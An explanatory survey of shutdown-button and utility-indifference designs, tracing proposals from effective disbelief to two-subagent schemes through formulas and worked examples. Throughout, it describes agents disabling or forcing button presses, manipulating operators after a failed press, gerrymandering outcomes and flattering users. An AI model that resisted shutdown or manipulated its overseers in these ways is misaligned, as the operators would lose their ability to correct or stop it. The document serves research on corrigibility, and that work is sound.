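The latest version of Armstrong's paper on indifference methods, written with Xavier O'Rourke, puts these ideas into a general framework. For any event $X$, the indicator $I_X(h)$ is the probability that $X$ happened given $h$, the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The event is unbiasable (Armstrong and O'Rourke now say "unriggable") if, from any point on, its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A distant coin toss is unbiasable because the agent can learn how the coin landed but can't make heads more likely on average. A button press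 is not unbiasable if the agent can reach the button.

Given two unbiasable events, the designers can attach a reward function to each and add them up:

$$R=I_{X_0}R_0+I_{X_1}R_1.$$

A compound reward weights each reward function $R_i$ by the probability the agent gives to the event $X_i$. An agent that currently gives $X_1$ a probability of 0.7 counts $R_1$ at 0.7 of its full value, and the weights change as it learns more. The agent may look for evidence about which event happened, but it can't gain by pushing the average weight towards the reward function that is easier to satisfy.

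The running example in the paper shows what happens when the event is biasable. A robot at a concert decides which guests get adult wristbands, and later works at the bar. Half of the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult two times in three. The robot loses 1 for each ID it checks. Humans check 1% of the guests themselves, correct any mistakes and penalize the robot 1 for each. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to a guest without one.

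The robot expects about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. The rule linking drinks to wristbands gives it a reason to hand out wristbands.

One way to correct the robot is effective disbelief, which makes an agent act as though an unbiasable event $Z$ could never happen. The designers fix the reward at a constant $c$ whenever $Z$ happens. The value of a policy is then

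$$c\,P(Z)+P(\neg Z)\,E[R\mid\neg Z].$$

Because $Z$ is unbiasable, $P(Z)$ and $P(\neg Z)$ are the same for every policy. Only the last factor varies, and an agent that actually believed $Z$ was impossible would maximise the same factor. If $Z$ is "no human checks this guest", the robot behaves as though a human will check everyone. Giving a teenager a wristband would then always lead to a fine and no sale, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

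In 2010 a commenter proposed a more direct method, setting the AI's prior probability of an explosion to zero. Armstrong replied that this would have the same effect but would make the AI believe impossible things. If it somehow survived a detonation, it would know that an impossible event had happened. If the AI instead gets a constant reward whenever the explosion occurs, its beliefs stay accurate, but it bets as if the explosion were impossible. For example, an agent whose reward is constant if a coin lands heads will stake everything it owns on tails to win a penny.

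Effective disbelief gives people very little control over a shutdown. Once $Z$ has happened, the agent's reward is $c$ whatever it does, so it has no reason to shut itself down or to do anything else. That is acceptable if explosives shut the agent down, since they need no cooperation from it, but a machine that has to bring its own work to a safe stop needs a goal that rewards it for doing so.

### When a press fails

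The causal counterfactual is meant to let the real button control the agent's behavior. Jessica Taylor describes a simple version in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. A hidden die determines one of three outcomes: with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ an invisible mechanism holds the button up, with the same probability another pushes it down, and otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die. It receives $U_N$ only if the first mechanism held the button up, and $U_S$ only if the second pushed it down.

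In every case that counts toward the objective, physical force on the button has no effect, so the agent has no reason to press it or guard it. When the agent sees the button go down, it can rule out the cases where a mechanism holds the button up. Only the cases that reward $U_S$ remain, so it shuts down. A person almost certainly pressed the button in the ordinary way, but the agent still shuts down because it can't distinguish that press from a mechanism forcing the button down.

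Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the method works if the agent cannot bias the two rare events and each event guarantees its own state of the button whatever the agent does. The agent must also never be able to rule out both events, and whether each one occurs must be independent of how much of the corresponding reward the agent gets. At the concert, the guests whom humans check can serve as the die. The robot cares only about those guests, but it usually can't tell who they are, so it treats everyone correctly.

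Before the button's state is settled, this agent pursues an average of the two goals. Taylor expects it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knows which goal applies. It will also make bad bets, because in the cases it cares about, the button's position is unrelated to whether anyone wanted to press it. For example, it would bet an ordinary observer that the operators' intentions don't affect the button.

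Taylor's second problem, which she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more serious. When the mechanism holds the button up, some operators will have pushed it and seen nothing happen. They may then try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. Their attempts would lower $U_N$, so the agent prefers plans that keep people from resisting after a failed press, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. People could promise not to react, but Taylor calls this "brittle and unrealistic".

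Armstrong's overview *All the indifference designs* argues that the mechanism makes the wrong comparison. The designers want the agent to be indifferent between people pressing the button and people choosing not to press it. The mechanism instead uses cases in which people tried to press it and failed, and people behave very differently in those cases. This also breaks the condition that the rare event be independent of the reward, since a failed press leads to resistance, which lowers $U_N$.

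The effect is substantial. If the operators have a 50% chance of wanting to press, then half of the cases that count towards $U_N$ are ones in which they pressed and the press failed. An agent might reasonably spend half of its effort on $U_N$ preparing for those cases. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, they occur on average once in two million runs, but the agent prepares for them in every run. If it does so by persuading the operators not to own bombs, they won't have any when the button works normally either. At a 90% chance of a press, the share of such cases rises to nine tenths, so the more likely the operators are to want to stop the agent, the more effort it puts into removing their other ways of stopping it.

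### What people would have chosen

The policy counterfactual does not need a rare event. It relies on what people would have decided if the agent had followed some fixed default policy, such as doing nothing. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains this with an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what the message was. If it must maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write the message itself. But if it must maximise the reward that people *would have* written in an hour's time had they never turned it on, forging a message gives it no information about what they would have written.

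To calculate this, the agent uses its history $h$ to estimate the initial state $s$ of the world, and then works out how likely the event $X$ would have been from each initial state under the default policy $\pi_0$:

$$I_Y(h)=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,P(X\mid s,\pi_0).$$

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in this formula, so the new event $Y$ is unbiasable. For the concert robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke use checking everyone's ID as the default policy. Under that policy, a person would have a wristband exactly when they are an adult, so the robot no longer gains by handing out wristbands. The robot never has to carry out the default policy, which would take a lot of work.

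Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where an agent can collect money, for a career in banking, or a stethoscope, for a career in medicine. A parent's answer determines which career is rewarded. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, minus 0.1 per move. The default policy is to ask the mother. In one setting, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". An ordinary learning agent avoids asking, because until it asks, each career's reward counts at half weight. It goes straight to the money, which it values at 4.9, although this earns $-0.1$ under the correct reward. The counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would have said, so it takes the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

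In another setting, each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer, and averages 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer, while the counterfactual agent averages 5.0. The experiment treats the mother's answer as correct by definition, so these scores show how the agents differ but not whether the default was well chosen.

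The agent needs a default and, what is harder, must be able to predict how people would have responded to it. People also give up actual control over the agent. Suppose the default is to do nothing, and the operators would never have shut down an idle machine. If the agent then does something alarming and they press the button, it can infer that its action alarmed them, but it carries on because they wouldn't have been alarmed under the default. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is unsuitable when people want their real decision to govern the agent.

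The policy counterfactual is uninfluenceable, which is a stronger property than being unbiasable. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the right reward function and the agent can only discover them. They illustrate the difference with a chess game in which a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The process is unbiasable because "White wins" is the goal half of the time either way. But the agent can still influence it, and it makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

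The same gap lets the agent manage the news again, because an unbiasable event fixes how often the button is pressed but not in which outcomes. In the coin toss example, heads is worth 10, tails is worth 0, and the chance of a press is 50% either way. With a compound reward, $U_N$ contributes $0.5\times5=2.5$. If the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed only on tails, the chance of a press is still 50%, but $U_N$ now contributes $0.5\times10=5$.

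### Shifting the weights back

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be biasable if people can modify it while it runs. A working shutdown button lets people do this. In a later proposal, Armstrong therefore lets the agent bias the button and corrects the agent's weights afterwards. He first presented this as a change to the agent's prior over reward functions, and also calls it weight translation.

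Let $w$ be the current weight on a reward function, and $p'$ the probability that people will choose it, as estimated after the next observation. If the agent takes action $a$, the new weight is

$$w'=p'+\big(w-E[p'\mid a]\big).$$

The bracketed term measures how far the action is expected to move the probability, and adding it cancels that expected shift. Averaged over the possible observations, $w'$ equals $w$, so no action can raise the expected weight. A particular observation can still change the weight a lot, which lets the agent learn what people want.

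In *Translation “counterfactual”*, a button press and no press are equally likely at first, and the agent then does something that raises the chance of a press to 3/4. Each result selects a different reward function, here $U_S$ for a press and $U_N$ for no press:

| | Before the action | After it, uncorrected | After it, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, agent follows $U_S$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
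| Press, agent follows $U_N$ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| No press, agent follows $U_N$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After the correction, each goal still has a total of one half. The agent also has accurate beliefs about the button, so nobody can win its money with a bet like the businessperson's.

Armstrong tested the method on a lottery that the agent has one chance in a million of winning. The two goals start at one half each, and the agent arranges for the button to stay unpressed only if its ticket wins. If it wins, $U_N$ has a weight of 1. If it loses, the corrected weight on $U_N$ is

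$$\frac{0.5-10^{-6}}{1-10^{-6}}\approx0.4999995,$$

and $U_S$ has the remaining 0.5000005. The expected weight on $U_N$ is $10^{-6}\times1+(1-10^{-6})\times0.4999995$, which is one half, as before. The agent has only spread the weight differently over winning and losing.

This removes nearly all of the agent's incentive to use the trick. If the prize adds a million to $U_N$ and nothing to $U_S$, the ticket is worth 0.5 to an agent that leaves the button alone and 1 to one that makes the arrangement, whereas the 2015 agent would have valued the arrangement at a million. A small incentive remains because the method controls bias but not influence. For the same reason, it corrects nothing in the coin example above, where the arrangement produces no bias.

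After a win, the formula would have given $U_N$ a weight of about 1.5 and $U_S$ a weight of about $-0.5$. To avoid this, Armstrong limits the weights to between 0 and 1 and picks the permitted values closest to the formula's. In the published version of the method, Armstrong and colleagues instead accept weights outside that range. *All the indifference designs* mentions that this may produce "unusual mixed reward functions". That understates the problem for a shutdown button, because an agent with a negative weight on $U_S$ gains by shutting down badly.

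Even with sensible weights, the agent drifts away from what people actually chose. In the example from *Translation “counterfactual”*, it ignores one in three button presses. In the lottery example, it almost always loses, and then half of its weight is still on $U_N$ even though the button is down. Armstrong argued that the drift would usually discourage biasing actions, since the agent tends to do better when people agree with the goal it is pursuing. He added that later manipulating people into agreeing with it would, on average, only undo its earlier manipulation.

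Neither point helps if the agent provokes the press by behaving badly, because the better it predicts that its conduct will make people want to stop it, the less effect the press has on its objective. Suppose the default chance of a press is 10%, and the agent does something so alarming that it expects a press for certain. The correction returns the expected weight on $U_S$ to 10%, so 90% of the agent's weight remains on $U_N$ when the operators press the button. If the agent had not foreseen their reaction, the press would have counted as an observation and moved all the weight to $U_S$.

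## Treating the button as set from outside and weighting both cases

Weight translation lets the agent influence its button and then shifts the weights on its two goals to cancel the effect. A simpler method leaves that influence out of the calculation altogether. The agent imagines that something outside its control presses the button, and works out how well an action would do under $U_S$. It then imagines that something holds the button up, and works out how well the same action would do under $U_N$. The action's score is a weighted average of the two:

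$$V(a)=q\,E[U_S\mid do(\text{press})\,;a]+(1-q)\,E[U_N\mid do(\text{no press})\,;a].$$

The weight $q$, a number between 0 and 1, doesn't have to equal the real probability of a press, whereas a compound reward weights each goal by the probability the agent assigns to an event. In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor's hidden die physically produces nearly the same objective, with the two rare mechanisms replacing the two interventions.

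### Why the agent leaves the button alone

Suppose a plan includes an hour spent persuading the operators not to press the button. The button is pressed under $do(\text{press})$ and not pressed under $do(\text{no press})$, whatever the operators think, so the hour gains nothing in either case and takes time away from other work. An hour spent provoking them into pressing is wasted for the same reason. Neither expectation depends on the probability of a press, and the agent's actions don't change $q$.

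The agent also chooses how to respond after seeing whether the button was pressed. Its response to a press affects only the $U_S$ term, so for any $q$ above 0 it picks the response that maximizes $U_S$, which is to shut down. Its first action comes before anyone knows whether the button will be pressed, so that action affects both terms, and $q$ sets how much the agent gives up under one goal to do better under the other.

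At $q=0$ the $U_S$ term disappears, so the agent plans like a $U_N$-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. Nothing in its objective favours shutting down, even after somebody presses it. With $q$ just above 0, the agent does shut down, but it does almost nothing beforehand to make the shutdown go well. Taylor describes this limit as a variant of utility indifference.

### Fixed weights without the intervention

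Fixing the weights is not enough if the agent conditions on the state of the button instead of intervening on it. The wiki article *utility indifference*, which surveys proposals of this kind, describes a version with this flaw called naive utility mixing, which uses weights of 0.75 for $U_N$ and 0.25 for $U_S$. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which is very bad under $U_N$. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every case without a press, and those cases carry three quarters of the weight. The agent behaves as though it had cut the chance of a hit from 99% to 25%.

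Participants in online discussions of these objectives call this way of managing the news gerrymandering, after the redrawing of electoral districts. In their example, an agent makes paperclips unless somebody presses a button that switches its goal to staples. Each goal has a weight of one half. The agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, with each number equally likely. It sees how many it has, may press the button, and then turns each unit into one paperclip or one staple.

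If the agent ignores the button, it expects to make 5.5 objects. Now suppose it presses the button only when it receives 10 units. It makes 10 staples when it presses and an average of 5 paperclips when it doesn't, because the other deliveries range from 1 to 9 units. Its score is $0.5\times10+0.5\times5=7.5$. The score gives the best delivery a weight of one half, although that delivery happens only one time in ten. The agent still makes only 5.5 objects on average.

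With interventions, the amount of material is unrelated to the button in both cases. The agent expects 5.5 staples under $do(\text{press})$ and 5.5 paperclips under $do(\text{no press})$. It therefore gains nothing by linking the button to the delivery or to the asteroid.

### How the weight changes behaviour

For example, an agent that runs a building site might have three possible first actions. It can build as fast as possible, with no safe way to stop the cranes (A). It can build more slowly and keep the site ready to stop at any hour (B). Or it can build nothing and spend the day making the site safe to abandon (C).

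| First action | $U_N$ under $do(\text{no press})$ | $U_S$ under $do(\text{press})$ | Score at $q=0.1$ | Score at $q=0.5$ | Score at $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

In general, A scores $10(1-q)$, B scores 7 and C scores $10q$. The agent picks A when $q$ is below 0.3, B when it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and C when it is above 0.7.

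These thresholds depend on the relative scale of the two utility functions. If the designers multiply $U_S$ by ten, B becomes worth 70 after a press and C becomes worth 100. The agent then switches from A to B at $q=3/73$, or about 0.04, and from B to C at $q=7/37$, or about 0.19. Multiplying $U_S$ by $k$ has the same effect as multiplying the odds $q/(1-q)$ by $k$, so the designers can't tell what a weight of 0.2 will make the agent do until they have fixed the scale.

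Adding a constant to $U_S$ does not change which action the agent chooses, because it raises the score of every action by the same amount. This improves on the fixed payoff for shutdown, where a payoff of 0 made the agent disable its button and a payoff of 200 made it force a press.

Carey and Everitt study a version called causal indifference, which gives the two cases equal weight and enforces obedience with a large penalty. Their $U_S$ is 0 if the agent shuts down and $-k$ if it doesn't, and their proof shows how large $k$ must be. Suppose the best expected $U_N$ is 10, and every policy that sometimes disobeys fails to shut down at least one time in 100. The proof then requires $k$ to be more than $2\times10/0.01=2000$. At that scale, cutting the risk of a failed shutdown by half a percentage point is worth as much to the agent as the full 10 it could expect from $U_N$. The agent will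 obey, but it may neglect its work to remove tiny risks of a failed shutdown.

### Where the weight comes from

A later suggestion, called causal utility mixing, is to fix the weights in advance according to how worried the designers are that they will need to shut the agent down. The agent keeps these weights from one step to the next, and changes to a single goal only when it knows for certain whether there has been a press. The person who suggested it had found no counterexample, but thought that such an agent must be irrational in some way and didn't know whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite itself. (The two-subagent design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* uses the same two interventions but does not add the terms together.)

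The designers could calculate $q$ from some default behaviour instead of choosing it directly. The forum post *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* considers separate distributions for the agent's real actions and for the actions that determine the button's probability. A reply to the post points out that the default may have little to do with what the agent really does. If the default is to act at random, people may never have a reason to press the button. The agent then gives the press almost no weight and makes no effort to check the button, even if its real actions would make the operators rush to press it.

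A fixed weight also makes the agent ignore warnings. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody then presses the button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and everything else is worth 0. The best plan is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns $0.5\times3+0.5\times2=2.5$ on average. But under the interventions, the coin carries no information about the button. With $q=0.5$, a paperclip scores 1.5 and a staple scores 1 however the coin lands, so the agent always makes a paperclip and earns only 1.5 on average.

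The coin stands for anything that tells the agent a press is coming, such as operators who look worried. People would like an agent to treat this as evidence that its goal may be wrong and begin a safe shutdown early, without trying to change the operators' decision. The intervention stops the agent from influencing the button by cutting every link between the button and its causes, including the warning signs.

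*All the indifference designs* mentions that the default probability could be updated with observations but not with the agent's own actions. In the coin example, $q$ would become 1 after heads and 0 after tails, so the agent would make the right object each time. The discussion of *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests one way to do this. The agent takes full account of everything it has already done and seen, but calculates the chance of a press as though its next action were random. After doing something alarming, it starts to watch the button, but it doesn't count this in advance as a reason for or against the action.

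The difficulty is that the agent may not want to keep updating. Before the coin lands, it scores its future behaviour with $q=0.5$ and treats the coin as unrelated to the button. Making a paperclip only after heads then looks worse than always making one:

$$0.5\times(0.5\times3)+0.5\times(0.5\times2)=1.25<1.5.$$

An agent that could rewrite its own code would therefore freeze $q$ at 0.5 before the toss, and would actually earn 1.5 instead of 2.5. The same discussion raises this worry in general terms. The reply favoring the idea of learning from evidence adds that the rule isn't reflectively stable, meaning an agent following it would choose to replace it.

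The most accurate weight would be the agent's full credence, its best estimate of the chance of a press, including the effect of the action it is considering. This brings manipulation back because the agent can now move weight from one term to the other, even though both interventions are still in the formula. Suppose the chance of a press on the building site is 0.5, disabling the button lowers $U_N$ by 1, and forcing a press lowers $U_S$ by 2. Under a fixed weight of 0.5, building fast with the button disabled scores $0.5\times9=4.5$, and forcing a press while preparing for shutdown scores $0.5\times8=4$. The agent prefers B with the button left alone, which scores 7. If the weight follows the agent's credence, disabling the button reduces the weight to 0 and forcing a press raises it to 1. Building fast with the button disabled then scores 9 and forcing a press scores 8, so the agent disables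 its button.

If $U_S$ is multiplied by ten, forcing a press while preparing for shutdown scores 80, so the same agent would do that instead. When the weight is fixed, the scale affects only how the agent divides its efforts, but when the agent can change the weight, the scale also determines whether it prevents or causes presses. The designers would have to make both goals equally attractive in advance, as with a fixed payoff for shutdown.

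### A weight that matches the agent's own behaviour

Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah looked for an accurate weight that the agent has no reason to change. Their proposal, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), applies to more than shutdown buttons. For example, an AI could maximise its reward signal while ignoring any effect that works by changing the program that calculates the reward, so it would have no reason to rewrite that program.

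The agent chooses a distribution $d$ over its actions, which lets it randomise. For the button, the rule compares each alternative $d'$ by the score

$$v_d(d')=\sum_b P(b\mid do(d))\;E[U\mid do(d'),\,do(b)],$$

where $b$ is the state of the button and $U$ is $U_N$ without a press and $U_S$ with one. The real behaviour $d$ determines how likely a press is, but the agent compares alternatives as though that probability would stay the same. A distribution is a solution if no alternative scores higher against the button probabilities that the distribution itself produces. This resembles a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A result called Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one solution exists.

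Conditioning on the button's state inside each case would reintroduce the asteroid trick and can leave the agent with no stable action. Suppose the asteroid is 99% likely to hit, a hit is bad under both goals, and the agent starts with a 10% chance of a press. If the agent presses the button exactly when the asteroid hits, the hit falls in the pressed case, which has only 10% of the weight. But this policy makes a press 99% likely, and at that weight the agent would rather press exactly when the asteroid misses. That makes a press only 1% likely, so the agent wants to switch back. Taylor and Olah's rule uses $do(b)$ in each case instead, so the agent gains nothing by linking the button to the asteroid.

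Their example is a game with four actions:

| Action | What happens to the button | Utility without a press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | Stays unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Agent presses it | 0 | 5 |
| Make ten paperclips | A human presses it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make nine paperclips | Stays unpressed | 9 | 0 |

No action is stable. If the agent shuts down immediately, nobody presses the button, and without a press it would have done better to make ten paperclips. If it makes ten paperclips, somebody presses the button, and with a press it would have done better to shut down. The agent does worse by pressing the button itself than by shutting down immediately, and worse by destroying the button than by making ten paperclips.

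The solution is to randomise. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent makes ten paperclips, which is then also the probability that the button is pressed. Shutting down scores $10p$ and making ten paperclips scores $10(1-p)$. These are equal at $p=1/2$, so the agent shuts down half the time and makes ten paperclips the other half. It never presses or destroys the button, as the rule was meant to ensure.

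The agent's planning gives each action a score of 5, but either action really earns 0, because the button is never pressed when the agent shuts down and always pressed when it makes ten paperclips. The 5 comes entirely from combinations that never happen. The wiki article suggests that an agent of this kind may misbehave because it gives little or no probability to the actual world. In this game, the agent puts half its weight on a case that doesn't occur.

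The same post describes a ten-step game. At each step, the agent can make a paperclip, press or destroy its button, or shut down for the rest of the game. A human presses the button once there are eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it. If the button is never pressed, the utility is the number of paperclips. If it is pressed, the utility is the number of steps the agent spends shut down. The agent can see the button throughout.

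The obvious plans fail here too. If the agent makes paperclips throughout, it causes a press and earns 0, but shutting down at the start would have earned 10 given that press. If it shuts down at the start, it earns 0, but making ten paperclips would have earned 10 given no press. The agent could also destroy the button and then make nine paperclips, or press the button and then shut down. Both plans earn 9, but the agent could have earned 10 with the button in the same state.

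The post's solution is to stop after seven paperclips half the time and after eight the other half. The button is then pressed half the time, and the plan scores $0.5\times7.5+0.5\times2.5=5$. However, the agent can do better by looking at the button. It can make eight paperclips, then shut down for the last two steps if the button has been pressed and make two more paperclips if it hasn't. Against a 50% chance of a press, that scores $0.5\times2+0.5\times10=6$, so the proposed mixture isn't stable.

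To find one that is, let $p$ again be the chance of a press. Shutting down at the start scores $10p$, and making paperclips until there is a press scores $2p+10(1-p)=10-8p$. These scores are equal at $p=5/9$, so the agent shuts down at the start with probability 4/9 and makes paperclips until someone presses with probability 5/9. This policy scores about 5.6 in the agent's planning but actually earns $5/9\times2$, or about 1.1. The agent stops making paperclips after a press, unlike in the solutions that troubled the post's author.

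But the agent rejects a much better plan that doesn't tamper with the button, which is to make seven paperclips and then shut down. Nobody would press, and the agent would actually earn 7. It rejects the plan because ten paperclips are better than seven in the case where nobody presses. Staying within limits that the operators accept is a way of influencing the button, and under this rule the agent gets no more credit for that than for sabotage. A fixed $q$ has the same effect. The agent has no reason to frighten the operators into pressing, or to behave well so that they won't need to.

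### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the method to any part of the world that designers don't want an agent to use as a means. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. A designer draws a diagram with arrows from the agent's action to everything it affects, then cuts the paths that lead from the action to the delicate part. The designer scores the action only by the effects that reach the reward along the remaining paths.

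The agent evaluates action $a$ as if the delicate part, $Z$, behaved as it would have under a default action $\bar a$. If $Z$ is the shutdown button, this gives the do-weighted objective with $q$ equal to the chance of a press under $\bar a$. Farquhar and colleagues list Taylor and Olah's rule as a special case. Carey and Everitt similarly describe causal indifference as cutting the path from the agent's first action to the human's instruction.

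The designers must still decide how $Z$ behaves. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulating a trusted default policy the most principled choice. If that is too difficult, the designers can use a rule for how $Z$ usually changes from its present state, or hold it at that state. $Z$ must not depend on the action the agent is considering, since that would restore the incentive. These are much the same choices as for $q$, and a rule that predicts presses from the present situation would let the agent respond to some warnings.

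A small experiment shows an agent responding to a delicate part of the world without exploiting it. The agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent that plans with the person's present position held fixed sees no benefit in pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent updates their position and takes the short path. Similarly, an agent with a do-weighted objective doesn't try to get its button pressed but does respond when somebody presses it.

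Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if its side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested this in a simulation of an article recommender, where people grow more interested in the topics they see. Treating people's preferences as delicate slowed the change in them but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Likewise, an agent with no incentive to influence whether its operators press the button could still distract or mislead them during its ordinary work.

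Carey and Everitt construct a case where causal indifference does not prevent manipulation. A human wants the agent to shut down half of the time and, unless manipulated, asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. Manipulation can stop them from asking, and it also earns the agent a little extra reward for an unrelated reason. For example, a chatbot whose goal is to keep people talking might flatter its users because flattery makes conversations longer. Causal indifference removes the gain from preventing a shutdown request but leaves the extra reward, so the agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever request arrives. The human's expected utility is $-1/4$, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. Their proof that causal indifference works therefore has to assume that the agent's best policy leaves the human able to ask for shutdown whenever it is needed.

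The choice of which event to intervene on also matters. If the designers intervene on the button, the agent has a reason to suppress resistance after a failed press, as Taylor showed. The forum post *Stop button* intervenes one step earlier, on whether a human tries to press. In the unpressed case nobody has tried, so there is no failed press for anyone to resist. The agent then needs a causal model in which trying to press is a separate event, and it has to recognise such attempts.

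## Two subagents that each assume a different button state

A weighted sum requires the designers to choose a weight and put $U_N$ and $U_S$ on a common scale. In their January 2024 forum post *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell instead suggested splitting the agent into two subagents, one planning for each goal, that must agree on everything the agent does.

The setting is again the three-step model. The working subagent wants to maximise

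$$E[U_N \mid do(\text{no press}),\ \text{observations}],$$

and the shutdown subagent wants to maximise

$$E[U_S \mid do(\text{press}),\ \text{observations}].$$

Each subagent plans as though the button will end up in its own preferred state, whatever else happens in the world. If either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action that the designers chose in advance. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* assumes that both subagents are very strong reasoners, that they can negotiate and sign binding contracts, and that the default is not the best outcome for either.

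### Betting control on the button

Wentworth and Lorell first claim that the subagents will bet all their influence on the state of the button. The working subagent agrees to follow the shutdown subagent's wishes if the button is pressed. It expects to lose nothing by this because it is certain that the button won't be pressed. The shutdown subagent is certain that the button will be pressed, so it agrees to follow the working subagent's wishes if it isn't. Once the button's state is known, whichever subagent was right has full control, so the agent pursues $U_S$ after a press and $U_N$ otherwise.

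This is an extreme case of a general result about agents that serve two parties with different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, because each expects $0.9\times30=27$ from it and only 20 from an even split.

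Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy settles bets in this way. (A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, each judging by their own beliefs.) The parties start with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. After the agent takes actions $a$ and sees observations $o$, party $j$'s weight becomes proportional to

$$w_j\,P_j(o\mid do(a)),$$

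where $P_j$ is the probability that party $j$ gave to those observations. The working subagent gave a press probability 0, so its weight falls to zero when it sees one.

A commenter asked whether the proposal would still work if each subagent were only 99.99% certain of its assumed button state. The formula suggests that it nearly would. If the weights start out equal, their ratio after a press is 0.0001 to 0.9999, so the agent would resist shutdown only if resisting gained about 10,000 times as much $U_N$ as it lost in $U_S$. That threshold is probably high enough for modest goals, but not for a $U_N$ that assigns enormous value to staying on.

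### What the veto protects

The second claim is that the agent's first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents, because otherwise one of them would veto it. The working subagent might want to build a successor that pursues $U_N$ forever and ignores the button, but the shutdown subagent would veto this because the successor would probably do worse than the default under $U_S$. In the discussion, Wentworth disputed a suggestion that Koen Holtman's 2019 correction terms had already solved this problem.

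The building site example from the previous section illustrates the veto. Suppose the default is to leave the site as it is, which is worth 2 to the working subagent and 5 to the shutdown subagent.

| First action | $U_N$ under $do(\text{no press})$ | $U_S$ under $do(\text{press})$ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the site as it is (default) | 2 | 5 | |
| A: build fast, with no safe way to stop | 10 | 0 | Shutdown subagent vetoes |
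| B: build more slowly, ready to stop | 7 | 7 | Both accept |
| C: make the site safe to abandon | 0 | 10 | Working subagent vetoes |

Multiplying $U_S$ by ten wouldn't change any of these responses, because each subagent compares the action with the default on its own scale. This is an advantage over a weighted sum, where the same change could make the agent switch actions.

However, the veto protects only the expected value of $U_S$. If the subagents can sign a contract to choose at random, they might take A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7. The shutdown subagent then expects $5/7\times7=5$, the same as from the default, so it has no reason to object. The working subagent expects about 7.9. But in two runs out of seven, the site has no safe way to stop. To make the agent keep the option of stopping in every run, the designers would have to give unsafe shutdowns a very low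 $U_S$ or forbid such lotteries.

### Why neither subagent tries to move the button

The third claim is that the agent won't try to influence the button, because neither subagent's model contains anything that can cause or prevent a press. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in this claim.

Vetoes wouldn't be enough without the interventions. *Why Not Subagents?*, an earlier post by the same two people, gives an example in which John and David share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. They both gain by agreeing to waive each veto some of the time, with the chances balanced so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. This replaces some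 of the mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which they both prefer.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, which Wentworth wrote shortly before the proposal, applies this to an agent that won't give anything up to swap a pressed outcome for an unpressed one, or the reverse. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a press, a 30% chance of a bad outcome without a press and a 20% chance of a good one. The agent could commit to causing a press in a third of the bad cases and preventing equally many presses in ways that lead to the good outcome. The chance of a press is still 50%, but the good outcome rises to 30% and the bad one falls to 20%. The operators lose control because the button is pressed in some cases where they wanted the agent to continue, and isn't pressed in some where they wanted it to stop.

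Under the interventions, neither subagent expects to gain from this contract. The working subagent believes the button will stay up regardless, so it sees using resources to cause and prevent presses as a waste.

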